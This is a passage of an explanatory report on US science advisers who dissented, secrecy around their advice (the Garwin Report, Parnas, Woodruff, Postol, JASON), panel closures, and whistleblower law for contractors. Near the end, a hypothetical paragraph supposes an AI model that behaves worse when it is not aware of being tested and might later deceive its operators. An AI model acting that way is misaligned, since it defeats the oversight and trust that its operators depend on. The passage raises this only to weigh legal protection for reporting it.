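Reuss spent months trying to get the Garwin Report, but the White House refused him. Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth and a representative of the Sierra Club, another environmental group, then requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. This 1966 law requires federal agencies to give their records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies. The government refused, and the two requesters sued Edward David, who had succeeded DuBridge as the president's science adviser.

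The trial judge dismissed the case because he thought that David's office was part of the president's own staff, not an agency, and that executive privilege protected the report. On 13 April 1971 a federal appeals court in Washington reversed him. Chief Judge Bazelon (1971), in *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr*, reasoned that the office did more than advise the president, since Congress had also given it the job of evaluating federal science programmes. It was therefore an agency, and the report was an agency record.

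Bazelon sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether an exemption applied, rather than ordering the report's release. The most likely exemption was the one for internal memoranda. Bazelon read it as protecting advice and opinion but not facts, unless the facts were "inextricably intertwined" with policymaking. Under this reading, an agency might have to release an adviser's noise measurements but could withhold the recommendation to cancel the aircraft. The government had never formally claimed executive privilege, so the court did not decide the scope of that privilege.

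On 17 August 1971, before the trial judge could apply the test, David sent the full report to Soucie's lawyer, writing that he wanted to dispel the impression that the government was hiding facts. In his letter, reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971), he added that other reviews had favoured continuing the programme. The panels of officials that reported in 1969, however, had mostly been critical. The judge dismissed the case as moot on 30 August. The report reached the public about five months after Congress had ended the programme, so the lawsuit helped later requesters more than the people who had wanted to use the report.

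### Did Garwin break a confidence?

Nixon defended secrecy on the grounds that people who wrote reports for presidents did so in confidence, and that some had been promised confidentiality. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who agreed with the result in *Soucie*, gave a fuller defence in a separate opinion. He made the familiar argument that secrecy protects candour, and added that the president answers to the public for the decision, whether the advice was good or bad.

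On this view, Garwin broke the spirit of the bargain even though he revealed no document. Congress wanted to hear from him largely because he had written the report, and anyone who heard him testify could guess what he had told the president. His critics can also use his comparison with a lawyer against him. A lawyer normally may not represent two clients who are fighting each other over the same matter, and by 1970 Congress and the White House were fighting over this aircraft.

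Garwin's supporters can answer that he also had an obligation to Congress, which had to vote the money. He advised the president first and testified only after the president had decided. He was a part-time adviser with a job at IBM, and he gave Congress evidence it could check. Meanwhile, officials were describing the aircraft to Congress in ways that were hard to reconcile with the advice they had received. The report's confidentiality still protected the president's private discussions, and Wilkey's argument requires only that protection. Garwin broke only the wider expectation that advisers would not criticise a decision, and Wilkey's reasons do not justify that expectation.

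The harder objection is that Garwin's public dissent may have harmed other advisers. In January 1973, days after his second term began, Nixon abolished both PSAC and the office that David had run. Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* says he did so "probably in significant part" because Garwin had gone public on missile defence and the airliner. Garwin thought that PSAC's conflict with supporters of missile defence had probably contributed, and he cited a note by an aide to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser: "We must get PSAC out of strategy." But that note concerns PSAC's secret reports to the White House, not public testimony, so PSAC might have made itself unwelcome even if every member had kept silent in public. If Garwin's testimony was a major cause, however, his dissent deprived later presidents of a source of independent advice, while Garwin himself went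 on advising governments for decades.

### The case for open advice

Primack and von Hippel thought advisers should speak out far more often. In every dispute they studied, they found that officials had ignored or publicly misrepresented much of the most important technical advice. They also found that scientists' public work had influenced the outcome more than their confidential advice had.

Primack and von Hippel's chapter on the adviser's dilemma answers three common defences of silence. The first is that an adviser, like a lawyer, owes loyalty to a client. They replied that this makes the public the government's opponent in a lawsuit, with nearly all the lawyers on the government's side. The second is that the elected president is responsible for policy, so the adviser only has to inform him. They answered that citizens hold the final responsibility in a democracy and cannot exercise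 it if they are misled. The third is that a lone scientist cannot win. They agreed that signing one petition usually achieves little, but pointed to scientists such as Shurcliff who had persisted and won.

They also explained why advisers keep putting off dissent. An adviser compares what he could achieve by speaking out now with what he might achieve later if he keeps his access. He can see the obstacles in the present fight but not those in future ones, so he overestimates his future influence and will tend to stay silent, even if he weighs the choice honestly. This adds a reason for the overestimate to Thomson's "effectiveness" trap, in which officials kept silent to save their influence for the next issue.

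Scientists may also hesitate because the danger is uncertain. Primack and von Hippel argued that the public should help decide which uncertain risks to accept. They quoted a PSAC panel on underground nuclear tests, which had said the public should not have to accept risks from purely internal government decisions if officials could release the information without endangering national security. The government also withheld that panel's report until the Senate Foreign Relations Committee forced its release.

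The two authors proposed that advisers should have a duty to alert the public to government policies that threaten its health and welfare. They said advisers should also speak out when officials damage public debate by misrepresenting or suppressing information. In *Toward an Open Advisory System*, the next chapter of the book, they argued that openness would also improve the advice, because other scientists could check it and officials would find it harder to pack a panel or intimidate its members.

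The weakness in their evidence is that they studied issues that had become national disputes, which seldom happens when private advice has already settled the matter. Eisenhower and Kennedy both refused to deploy missile defences after hearing from their advisers in private. Garwin also credited a one-day White House workshop in 1965 with helping to make ordinary airliners much quieter. Their cases show that confidential advice often fails once officials have committed themselves to a project, but not how often it works before then.

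### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972. Under the act, agencies must announce each advisory panel's meetings in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily bulletin, and say which parts will be closed and why. They must also make the panel's minutes, working papers and reports available to the public. An annual report to Congress must list the members' names and occupations.

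Under the Act, the *Federal Register* soon carried about ten meeting notices a day. A lawyer working for the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader threatened to sue and got parts of the meetings of the government's nuclear reactor safety advisers opened to the public. Outsiders could not have made such a threat effectively before the Act, because they often did not know when a panel was meeting.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act borrowed the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies could close meetings that dealt with military secrets, trade secrets or, under the government's interpretation, the exchange of internal views. In 1976 Congress replaced these grounds with a list that dropped internal views but kept classified matters. A review of a civilian airliner would now be much harder to hide, but the panel that wrote Garwin's yearly memos on missile defence could still have met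 in private.

In 1974 Primack and von Hippel identified other gaps. The Act set no punishment for officials who misused the exemptions, and a lawsuit could take longer than the policy debate. The Act also appeared not to cover panels that agencies hired through the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. The council had about 800 panels, nearly half of the scientific panels that advised the executive branch. In 1997 Congress applied some of the openness rules to these panels. The Act also did nothing to protect individual advisers, so a president could still drop someone whose report an agency had to publish.

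### Parnas and the software for a missile shield

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. His Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars", would use weapons in orbit to destroy Soviet missiles soon after launch. No White House committee with PSAC's standing reviewed the plan in advance. Scientists inside and outside the programme argued about it in very different ways.

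David Parnas, a computer scientist who had long advised the Navy on software, joined a Pentagon panel in 1985 to study the computing that the missile shield would need. The panel paid $1,000 a day. He attended its first meeting and resigned in June. With his resignation letter he sent eight short essays explaining why nobody could write software for the shield that the country could trust, and *American Scientist* published them that autumn.

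He argued that programmers make software reliable by releasing it and fixing the errors users find. Nobody could test the shield's software in a real nuclear attack, and an attack would be over before anyone could repair a fault. The programmers would also have to predict what Soviet warheads and decoys would look like, although the Soviet Union could change them. Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and infer that it will bear those in between, but one small mistake can make a program fail completely in a case nobody tried. He concluded that the United States could never trust the shield enough to give up its own missiles.

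Parnas's argument did not depend on secrets, and it held however good the classified sensors and lasers might be. Officials could not reply that he would change his mind if he saw the files, because he had been given access to the programme and had left it. His former colleagues on the panel disagreed, concluding that the software was feasible if designers split the system into parts that could work independently. They also criticised the Pentagon's contractors for treating software as an afterthought. Parnas's argument is strongest against the near-perfect shield that Reagan had described, and weaker against a partial defence, which might discourage an attack by making its results uncertain.

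Parnas lost his fee and his place on the panel but kept his career, since he was a university professor and did not depend on the programme. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned of a significant risk that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war, much as Parnas had argued. Kanakia's *Who Speaks for Science?* reports that Rebecca Slayton, a Stanford lecturer, found that computing experts influenced the debate over missile defence in some ways but not in others. Parnas made software a central question for the programme, but he did not persuade the government to stop paying for it.

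### Woodruff and the X-ray laser

Roy Woodruff had better evidence than Parnas but was not free to publish it. He ran nuclear weapons design at Livermore, the California laboratory that Edward Teller had helped to found. Its scientists were studying a laser that would use a nuclear explosion to send beams of X-rays at distant missiles. Woodruff supported the research but objected to what Teller was telling the government about it.

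In December 1983 Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering, although scientists were still trying to establish the basic physics. A year later he told senior officials that a single device the size of a desk might be able to destroy the whole Soviet force of land-based missiles. Woodruff drafted letters correcting both claims, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not send them.

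Everything about the dispute was classified, so Woodruff could not show outside physicists the claims or the test results. In October 1985 he resigned as head of weapons design but stayed at Livermore, where managers moved him to a small, windowless office. Colleagues called it "Gorky West", after the city where the Soviet Union had exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Woodruff complained to the University of California, which ran the laboratory. Newspapers reported the affair in 1987, and the university eventually upheld his complaint. He later moved to Los Alamos.

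His dissent came too late to affect the most important decision of the period, which Reagan made at a summit in Iceland in October 1986. He turned down deep cuts in nuclear weapons because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted limits on testing the shield. The X-ray laser was only one part of the programme, and it is unknown whether accurate reports about it would have changed Reagan's mind. But officials had heard Teller's estimates without Woodruff's corrections. The government ended work on the laser in the early 1990s without producing a weapon.

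### Postol and data that became secret

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had once advised the head of the Navy, relied mainly on public evidence. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Army announced that its Patriot missiles had intercepted nearly all the Iraqi Scud missiles they had engaged. Postol and a colleague studied television footage frame by frame. They saw Patriots exploding far from their targets and Scud warheads continuing to the ground, and concluded that the success rate was probably close to zero.

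Postol published his criticism in the journal *International Security*. In 1992 Pentagon investigators told him that the article contained classified information and that he should not discuss it, although libraries already held copies. He kept discussing it and testified to Congress that April. The Army lowered its original estimates, and in September the GAO reported that the strongest evidence supported a successful interception in only about 9 percent of engagements. Postol's own estimate of a nearly zero success rate remained open to dispute because video cameras could miss events between frames.

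In 2000 Postol turned to the system President Clinton was considering to defend against a few missiles from countries such as North Korea. The engineer Nira Schwartz had sued her former employer, a defence contractor, alleging that it had exaggerated results from a 1997 flight test. Postol studied documents from her case and concluded that the interceptor could not reliably tell warheads from decoys. He wrote to the White House in May, and the Pentagon then classified his letter.

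In June 2000 investigators came to Postol's office and asked him to read a classified document. He refused, because reading it might have limited what he could say. On 1 September Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor, saying the technology was not yet proven. An interceptor had failed in a test that July, which probably influenced the decision more than Postol's letter. Garwin, who shared Postol's objections, later wrote that officials should have listened to him "more attentively".

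Postol spent years in disputes with the Pentagon, and later with MIT over a study of the same flight test, but he had tenure and kept his job. His letter was already circulating on the internet when it was classified, but classification kept people with security clearances from openly confirming or correcting his analysis.

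## The JASON group

JASON, named after the Greek hero, is a group of scientists who give the U.S. government secret advice. It began in January 1960, when about 20 physicists agreed to advise the government on nuclear matters. It outlasted the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Nixon closed in 1973, and was still writing reports in 2026. Its history is the longest test of whether scientists can keep a government's secrets and stay independent of it.

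### How it works

As the science writer Ann Finkbeiner described it in *JASON past, present, and future* (2011), the group had 30 to 40 members, mostly eminent academics, all with top-secret clearances. They met for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, and answered questions from five to ten government agencies, which JASON calls its sponsors. Members earned 850 dollars a day in 2004, about a tenth of what they could earn from industry.

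JASON's leaders choose its new members, who can stay as long as they like unless the leaders ask them to leave. The Pentagon picks the scientists on its other boards, many of whom come from defence companies.

JASON accepts only questions with a technical answer and does not advise on policy. It once told the Pentagon that an electric gun could shoot farther and faster than ordinary artillery but that nobody could make it small enough for a tank, and the Pentagon ended the programme. The rule makes it hard to accuse members of acting politically, but it excludes much of what earlier advisers had dissented about. Under this rule, the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 could have estimated its chance of working but not argued against building it.

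Most of the money passes through one main contract. A government office hires a non-profit company, currently the MITRE Corporation, to run the group, and other agencies can order studies through the same contract. JASON's members decide who joins the group. The agency that orders a study owns the result, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019), and therefore decides who reads it. Twelve of the fourteen reports JASON wrote in 2018 were classified.

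Members told Finkbeiner that secret research needs their scrutiny because small, isolated teams do it and cannot send it out for ordinary review. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department official, gave an example in a 2019 letter to *The Washington Post*. He had paid JASON 20,000 dollars to assess a proposed bomb that would use the metal hafnium to fit the power of a small nuclear weapon into a hand grenade. The members found fatal flaws, and Congress soon stopped the programme.

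### Three studies of the Vietnam War

In the summer of 1966 JASON studied the American bombing of North Vietnam, which was meant to stop soldiers and supplies from moving south. Fifteen members wrote that it had killed a great many people and barely slowed the traffic. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972) reports that a second study, in 1967, found the bombing had "no measurable effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war. According to the Pentagon's secret history of the war, the first study had a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. In January 1967 McNamara told senators that no bombing he could contemplate would significantly reduce the flow.

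The members also proposed an alternative, an electronic barrier, described in *JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023). Near the coast it would consist of mines, barbed wire and detectors. Farther inland, sensors would pick up noise, vibration and heat along the jungle supply routes and send signals to computers in Thailand, which would direct aircraft to the spot. McNamara ordered it built that September. A 1973 article in *Science* reported that the idea had come from a Harvard law expert and defence strategists, and that JASON had only endorsed it.

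Marvin Goldberger, JASON's first chairman, later complained that the Pentagon had made the barrier "an add on, and not a substitute" for bombing. The members had thought they were offering a way to kill fewer civilians. They could not control how the Pentagon used the idea, and because the study was secret, they could not publicly object that it had been misused.

In the third study, Dyson, Gomer and two colleagues examined whether the United States should use small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They advised against it, because the enemy offered few suitable targets and American forces would suffer badly if the other side copied the tactic. Steven Weinberg, one of the four, later admitted that they had expected this conclusion from the start and had left their ethical reasons out of the report. Seymour Deitchman, an official at the institute that then housed JASON, recalled that, as far as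 he knew, talk of using nuclear weapons stopped after the study. The government declassified the report only in 2002.

### Exposure and protest

The public learned of this work in June 1971, when newspapers published parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the war. Antiwar activists then began targeting individual members. In April 1972 protesters occupied the physics building at Columbia University, where five members worked. In Paris that June, demonstrators stopped the Nobel laureate Murray Gell-Mann from giving a lecture on particle physics. When asked about his work for the Pentagon, he replied, "I am not free to answer", according to Science for the People, a radical scientists' group.

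Sidney Drell was more willing to talk. In Rome he spent ten minutes discussing JASON and advice to governments before he began his lecture, but a larger crowd came back with a bullhorn and he gave up. At a summer school in Corsica he offered to discuss JASON after his first physics lecture. The protesters wanted him to denounce it, and the school closed a week early. Physics Today reported in October 1972 that demonstrators had picketed the New York homes of two JASON members at Columbia. One of them, Henry Foley, said the aim was to force members to resign. After activists published a list of names that December, JASON's chairman complained that callers had threatened to kill members' children.

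The protesters used ugly tactics, but they also had a serious argument. In *Protestors vs Jason*, a letter the magazine printed in April 1973, they wrote that JASON had played "an inventive and active role" in advising the Pentagon on the war. Some of them had worked with the Russell Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry that sent scientists to Vietnam in 1966 and 1967. Its physicists reported that American fragmentation bombs were useless against concrete and steel and designed to kill people. They published their findings and thought that advisers who worked in secret only imagined they had influence.

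McNamara's change of mind suggests that the influence was real. After the summer of 1966 he recommended no further major escalation of the bombing, although the failure of raids on North Vietnam's fuel stores seems to have swayed him too. But the bombing went on until 1968, and the barrier added to it. The tribunal did not stop the war either, and many people dismissed its verdict because its organisers had opposed the war from the start. Fifteen of the Pentagon's own advisers would have been much harder to dismiss, but voters and most of Congress learned of their findings only five years later, through a leak.

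### Staying, leaving and not saying

Goldberger called American involvement in Vietnam "completely immoral", yet he defended JASON and blamed the military for how it had used the advice. Freeman Dyson wrote that he had worked only on the nuclear study and was proud of it. The astronomer Edwin Salpeter said that working with the military was always a dilemma for a scientist devoted to peace, but that he and others had hoped to prevent a nuclear war. Some members who opposed the war left, and others moved JASON towards civilian subjects such as climate and acid rain. Lewis Branscomb left after the Vietnam work to run the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory (Aaserud 1986, *Lewis Branscomb*, oral history).

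Finkbeiner interviewed 36 members, roughly half of the group, for her 2006 book *The Jasons*, according to *The Secret History of the JASONs* (Aftergood, 2006). People who agree to such interviews have probably made peace with their choice, so those who left in anger may be missing. A reviewer in Physics Today wrote that she had left some stories unfinished, more to respect her interviewees' wishes than to protect secrets. Most of the events were decades old by then, and loyalty or embarrassment held these members back more than the law did.

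JASON members could still criticise the government on other subjects. Richard Garwin campaigned against the supersonic airliner while he belonged to JASON, and Drell and Goldberger contradicted the Pentagon over missile defence.

### How sponsors can push back

In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which held JASON's main contract and supplied nearly half its budget, told the group to admit three people. JASON replied that they did not meet its standards, and DARPA ended the contract that March. After many calls and letters, the Pentagon office above DARPA took JASON on in June. Finkbeiner thinks an adviser is worth having only if it is "independent enough to divorce you". JASON could survive the break with DARPA because another Pentagon office wanted its advice.

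Sponsors can also keep a report from the public without classifying it. The 2009 report that the Pentagon withheld as deliberative had criticised the Pentagon's own basic research. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the report stated that independent experts generally did not review the balance of that research. The Agriculture Department gave the same reason for withholding an unclassified 2016 report on ways to estimate crop production, and that refusal was under appeal in April 2019. In February 2021 the Department of Defense (2021) answered Aftergood's January 2015 request for JASON records by withholding all 528 pages it had found. The Pentagon's own manager for JASON made the decision.

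The most serious threat to the group came in 2019. On 28 March, three days before its five-year contract was due to expire, the Pentagon cancelled the bidding for the next one. In a letter, it said that the research office now needed only one study, so a contract for many "does not make economic sense". The cancellation would also have stopped other agencies from ordering studies through the Pentagon. The group cost about $7 million a year.

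Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether unwelcome advice led it to cancel JASON's contract. The research office refused to discuss the decision, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, and an official who explained the contract in detail did not know the reason. JASON's members were careful too. Its chairman, Russell Hemley, would not blame hostility to science, and another member said in the Project On Government Oversight's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* that "we're at a very delicate time". Advisers who hope to get a contract back have a good reason not to criticise the people who cancelled it.

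The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, had three JASON studies under way and stepped in within a month. It signed a $5 million deal in June and extended it the following January, according to Defense Daily. In December 2019 Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON. The Pentagon then requested no money for one, so the House of Representatives added $3 million. By December 2020 the Pentagon was again sponsoring JASON and planned to seek bids to run it, the Federation of American Scientists reported.

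### The plutonium report of 2026

JASON completed a congressionally ordered study for the nuclear weapons agency in March 2026. The study's cover gives MITRE's address, so MITRE presumably still runs the group. Public sources do not show who now holds the main contract, how long it lasts, how much it pays or how many members JASON has.

The study concerned plutonium pits, the cores of American nuclear weapons. The agency wants to make new ones at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, arguing in part that the old ones are ageing. The full report is secret. JASON also wrote a two-page summary marked "unclassified", though its cover limited distribution to the agency and its contractors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the programme, requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency released it with all the findings blacked out, citing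 the exemption for internal deliberations. The group published the redacted pages in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) and asked whether the agency was suppressing science that ran counter to its plans.

The agency released the text on 7 August, less than a month later. In *Plutonium Aging* (2026), JASON found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes seen so far did not call present weapons into question. It also advised the agency to establish the capacity to make pits, which "may be needed" if problems appear later. Critics said the study undermined the case for urgent production, which is fair because the agency had written in January that many pits would need replacing "in the coming years". But the Union of Concerned Scientists went too far in saying that JASON had found no risk from ageing, since the members judged present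 performance and expected better predictions by 2030.

Nothing in the two pages looks sensitive, and the agency's quick reversal suggests it had no strong reason to withhold them. Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* that the agency was still withholding the full report, so outsiders cannot check how JASON reached its findings or how large the uncertainties are.

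### The closing of other panels

JASON lost its Pentagon contract in the same week that the Navy announced the end of its own science panel, the Naval Research Advisory Committee, which Congress had created in 1946. The notice of 29 March 2019 gave no reason, and a spokesman later said only that the decision fitted a goal of improving "the utility of advisory committees", according to Reuters' *Under Trump, expert advisory panels on the decline*. The closure may have been a side effect of how the Navy had organised its panels. It had earlier placed the committee under a policy panel, and when the Navy's leaders abolished that panel, the committee ended too. The committee was closed even though a Navy official said of its members that "they stay between the lines".

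In June 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to close at least a third of the advisory panels that Congress had not created. The federal government had about 1,000 panels in total, according to C&EN's *Trump orders US government agencies to cut advisory panels* (2019). In 2017 White House aides had tried to disband a State Department committee of historians, but backed down when the department pointed out that Congress had established it.

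Trump's second-term cuts, which followed another order in February 2025, went much further. The journal *Nature* counted more than 100 closed science panels in an analysis that Scientific American reprinted as *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. The closed panels included one on long COVID that had never met. The Department of Health and Human Services closed 77 panels in 2025, compared with two in the 2024 fiscal year. It had 273 panels in January 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*. The National Science Foundation closed 14 of its 52 panels and NASA closed 6 of 11, while the Energy Department merged six into one. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts 150 closures at science agencies in 2025, according to WYSO's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026).

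The White House called the panels that were shut down "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", and some probably were. Carrie Wolinetz, a former official who ran several panels at the National Institutes of Health, agrees that some outlive their purpose. The other changes are harder to explain as savings. The health department held 91 open panel meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 255 in the previous ten years.

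Officials also kept some panels but replaced their members. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines, accusing them of conflicts of interest. He appointed others, some with a history of scepticism about vaccines. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the new members, ruling that their selection probably broke the legal requirement for balanced panels. In April the administration dismissed the whole board that oversees the National Science Foundation, 22 people by *Nature*'s count and 25 by that of the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Environmental Protection Agency's science board came back with 11 fewer members, and several of those now on it are from the chemical industry.

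After the government closed the Census Bureau's science committee in March 2025, members set up their own version and published recommendations, which they could do because their evidence was public. If the government disbanded a panel of nuclear weapons reviewers, the reviewers would have nothing they could lawfully publish, and they would lose access to new data as soon as their work ended.

### What choosing its own members protected

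In 2002 DARPA could not place three people on JASON, whereas Kennedy could replace a committee of 17. Sponsors who want to know whether a technology works value this independence. One told Finkbeiner that an agency's own board may politely recommend more research on a bad idea, while giving the same idea to JASON is "like throwing raw meat to a lion". Congress also values it, and has sometimes refused to renew a programme's funding until JASON had reviewed the programme.

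Groups that choose their own successors tend to choose people like themselves, and in 2011 only a tenth of JASON's members were women. Outsiders also have no say in who gets such access to secrets, which troubled the protesters of 1972.

JASON survived in 2002 and 2019 because other offices wanted its work, not because it controlled its membership. In 2019 Congress also insisted that it continue. The members could refuse DARPA's candidates, but in July 2026 the nuclear weapons agency decided whether the public could read their two-page unclassified summary.

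## Legal protection for disclosures by contractors and cleared staff

American law protects a scientist who reports a danger to the right official, but not one who gives classified evidence of it to a newspaper. The right official and the strength of the protection depend on whether the scientist works for a federal agency, a contractor or an intelligence service.

### Federal employees

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which Congress strengthened in 2012, covers most civilian employees of federal agencies. It protects them when they disclose what they reasonably believe, even if mistakenly, to be a breach of a law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific ...".

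The law protects federal employees who disclose unclassified evidence of wrongdoing or public danger to anyone, including a reporter, unless a statute forbids its release. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a television reporter that the government was taking marshals off overnight flights despite a warning of hijackings. His agency dismissed him for breaking its regulations on sensitive security information. The Supreme Court ruled for MacLean in 2015, reasoning that an agency's regulation is not a statute and so could not remove the protection.

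To be protected, a disclosure of classified information must go to an inspector general, an official chosen by the agency head, or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates reprisals against federal employees. A later law also protects employees' disclosures to Congress, but only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. Someone who gives the same information to a reporter loses the protection and risks prosecution.

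An employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the reprisal. Evidence that the manager knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards can be enough. The agency must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. The Merit Systems Protection Board can order reinstatement, back pay and damages.

That remedy is limited because the Supreme Court's ruling in the Egan case prevents the board from examining the reasons for withdrawing a clearance. From January 2017 to March 2022, the board also had too few members to rule on appeals, so a scientist who won before one of its judges could wait years for a final decision.

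The 2012 amendments protect employees who report that someone has distorted or suppressed research, if doing so amounts to one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or will cause one. They do not protect disagreement with lawful policy decisions, unless the employee reasonably believes that the decision shows one of the listed wrongs. A government physicist who thinks a missile programme is lawful and competently run but a bad idea therefore has no protection under this Act for saying so.

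Wagner (2026), in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, reported that the Trump administration was considering drastically expanding agencies' use of confidentiality agreements with employees, and that Virginia Democrats had proposed letting whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplined them for breaking one.

### Employees of contractors

Two other statutes protect people who work for contractors, subcontractors and organisations with federal grants. 10 U.S.C. 4701 covers work for the Defense Department and NASA, and 41 U.S.C. 4712 covers most civilian agencies. According to the National Law Review (2026), employees may report gross mismanagement of a contract, gross waste of federal money, abuse of authority over a contract, a breach of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. These categories are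 close to those for federal employees.

The two statutes list the permitted recipients, who include members of Congress and committee staff, inspectors general, GAO, the officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, the courts, and company managers responsible for dealing with misconduct. Journalists are not on the list. If MacLean had worked for a security contractor, he could not have relied on these statutes after talking to a television reporter, even though his information was unclassified. Contractors' employees may still criticise a project using public facts, but these laws do not stop the company from dismissing them for it.

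The burden of proof is the same as for federal employees. An employee has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who investigates unless the complaint is frivolous or outside the statute. The agency head then decides whether to order a remedy. If the head refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, back pay and lawyers' fees. No employer can make an employee sign these rights away. The National Law Review notes that a November 2026 executive order on contractors' dealings with Congress does not override these rights.

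The hypothetical researcher, whose employer supplies an AI model to a defence agency, could therefore report the failed test to the Defense Department's inspector general. Neither statute frees her from her secrecy agreement, so she would have to report through a secure channel to a cleared recipient. Her employer could not lawfully dismiss her for reporting it, provided the failure fits one of the listed categories.

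She would lose this protection if her customer were an intelligence agency. Both statutes exclude intelligence agencies, as well as disclosures about their activities by contractors' employees. Some of the largest of these agencies, such as the National Security Agency, are part of the Defense Department, so two engineers at the same company who test the same model for that department could have different rights.

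Secrecy can also defeat a claim in court. The False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government, also prohibits reprisals. Nira Schwartz, the engineer whose case was the source of Theodore Postol's documents on missile defence, sued her former employer under that Act. The government told the court that a trial would expose state secrets, and the judge dismissed the suit, so no jury decided whether the company had exaggerated its test results.

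Some older contracts fall outside the civilian statute, which Congress passed in 2013. In September 2026, the House approved a bill that would close this gap for one department, Housing and Urban Development, according to The Lobby News' *Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*. The bill then went to a Senate committee.

### Intelligence staff and contractors

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets intelligence employees and contractors report an "urgent concern" to Congress. This includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity involving classified information, but not "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate.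 If the inspector general does not pass it on, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the head of the agency and get instructions on how to do so securely.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not ban reprisals. President Obama issued a ban in 2012, which Congress put into statute for employees in 2014 and extended to contractors' staff in 2018. Agencies also may not withdraw a clearance to punish a protected report. A person who believes an agency has done so can appeal within the agency, then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case.

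Intelligence staff have weaker protection than other federal employees. In a dispute over a clearance, an intelligence agency only has to show that it would more likely than not have taken the same action without the disclosure, and reviewers must give "utmost deference" to its assessment of the security threat. The review panel can recommend a remedy but cannot order one. The statute leaves enforcement of the ban on reprisals to the president, so intelligence staff cannot normally take a claim of reprisal to court.

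Thomas Drake, an official at the National Security Agency, supported a complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general that the agency had wasted a great deal of money on a data-analysis system when it had a cheaper one. He later gave information to a newspaper reporter, and maintained that none of it was classified. In 2010 the government charged him under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a minor offence of misusing a computer. He was prosecuted even though his complaint was largely technical and he had used the official channel first.

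### What counts as a "substantial and specific danger"

The danger category matters most to scientists whose employers have broken no law, because it does not require them to identify a broken rule or wasted money. But the danger must be "substantial and specific", and judges have held that a speculative danger does not qualify.

The leading case began in December 2003, when Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told *The Washington Post* that her force was short of officers and that accidents had increased on a parkway near Washington where two officers patrolled instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department dismissed her. In 2008 a federal appeals court told the board to consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. In 2010 the court found that her statement about the parkway met the test, and the board later ordered her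 reinstatement.

Chambers could cite a named road, a number of officers and accidents that had already happened. The researcher has comparable evidence if her test shows how often a targeting model mistakes a certain kind of civilian vehicle for a military one, and the agency is about to use the model. The harm is grave and near, and she can explain how it would happen. Her employer's lawyer might still argue that "public" safety does not include soldiers or people in a foreign war.

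Suppose instead that she finds that a model behaves worse when it does not recognise that it is being tested, and fears that a later version will deceive its operators about something important. Nobody can say how likely that is or when it would happen. The court's test gives weight to severity, but uncertainty about likelihood and timing would count against her. A careful scientist will also describe that uncertainty honestly, which makes the danger sound more speculative. Many reports about risks from advanced AI would probably fail the court's test unless the author could tie them to a particular use.

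Much of the dissent of earlier decades would also go unprotected. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 disagreed with a lawful policy, and the weapon did not yet exist. Roy Woodruff would have a better case, because he alleged that Edward Teller was giving officials false accounts of a programme they were paying for.

### How well the channels work

Few employees of federal contractors use their legal protection against reprisal. GAO found in 2017 that inspectors general at 14 departments had received fewer than 130 reprisal complaints from employees of contractors and grant holders in the civilian statute's first two and a half years, and had investigated about a third of them. Millions of people work for federal contractors, and reprisals are unlikely to be so rare. Most people who suffer one probably do not know about the law or do not trust it.

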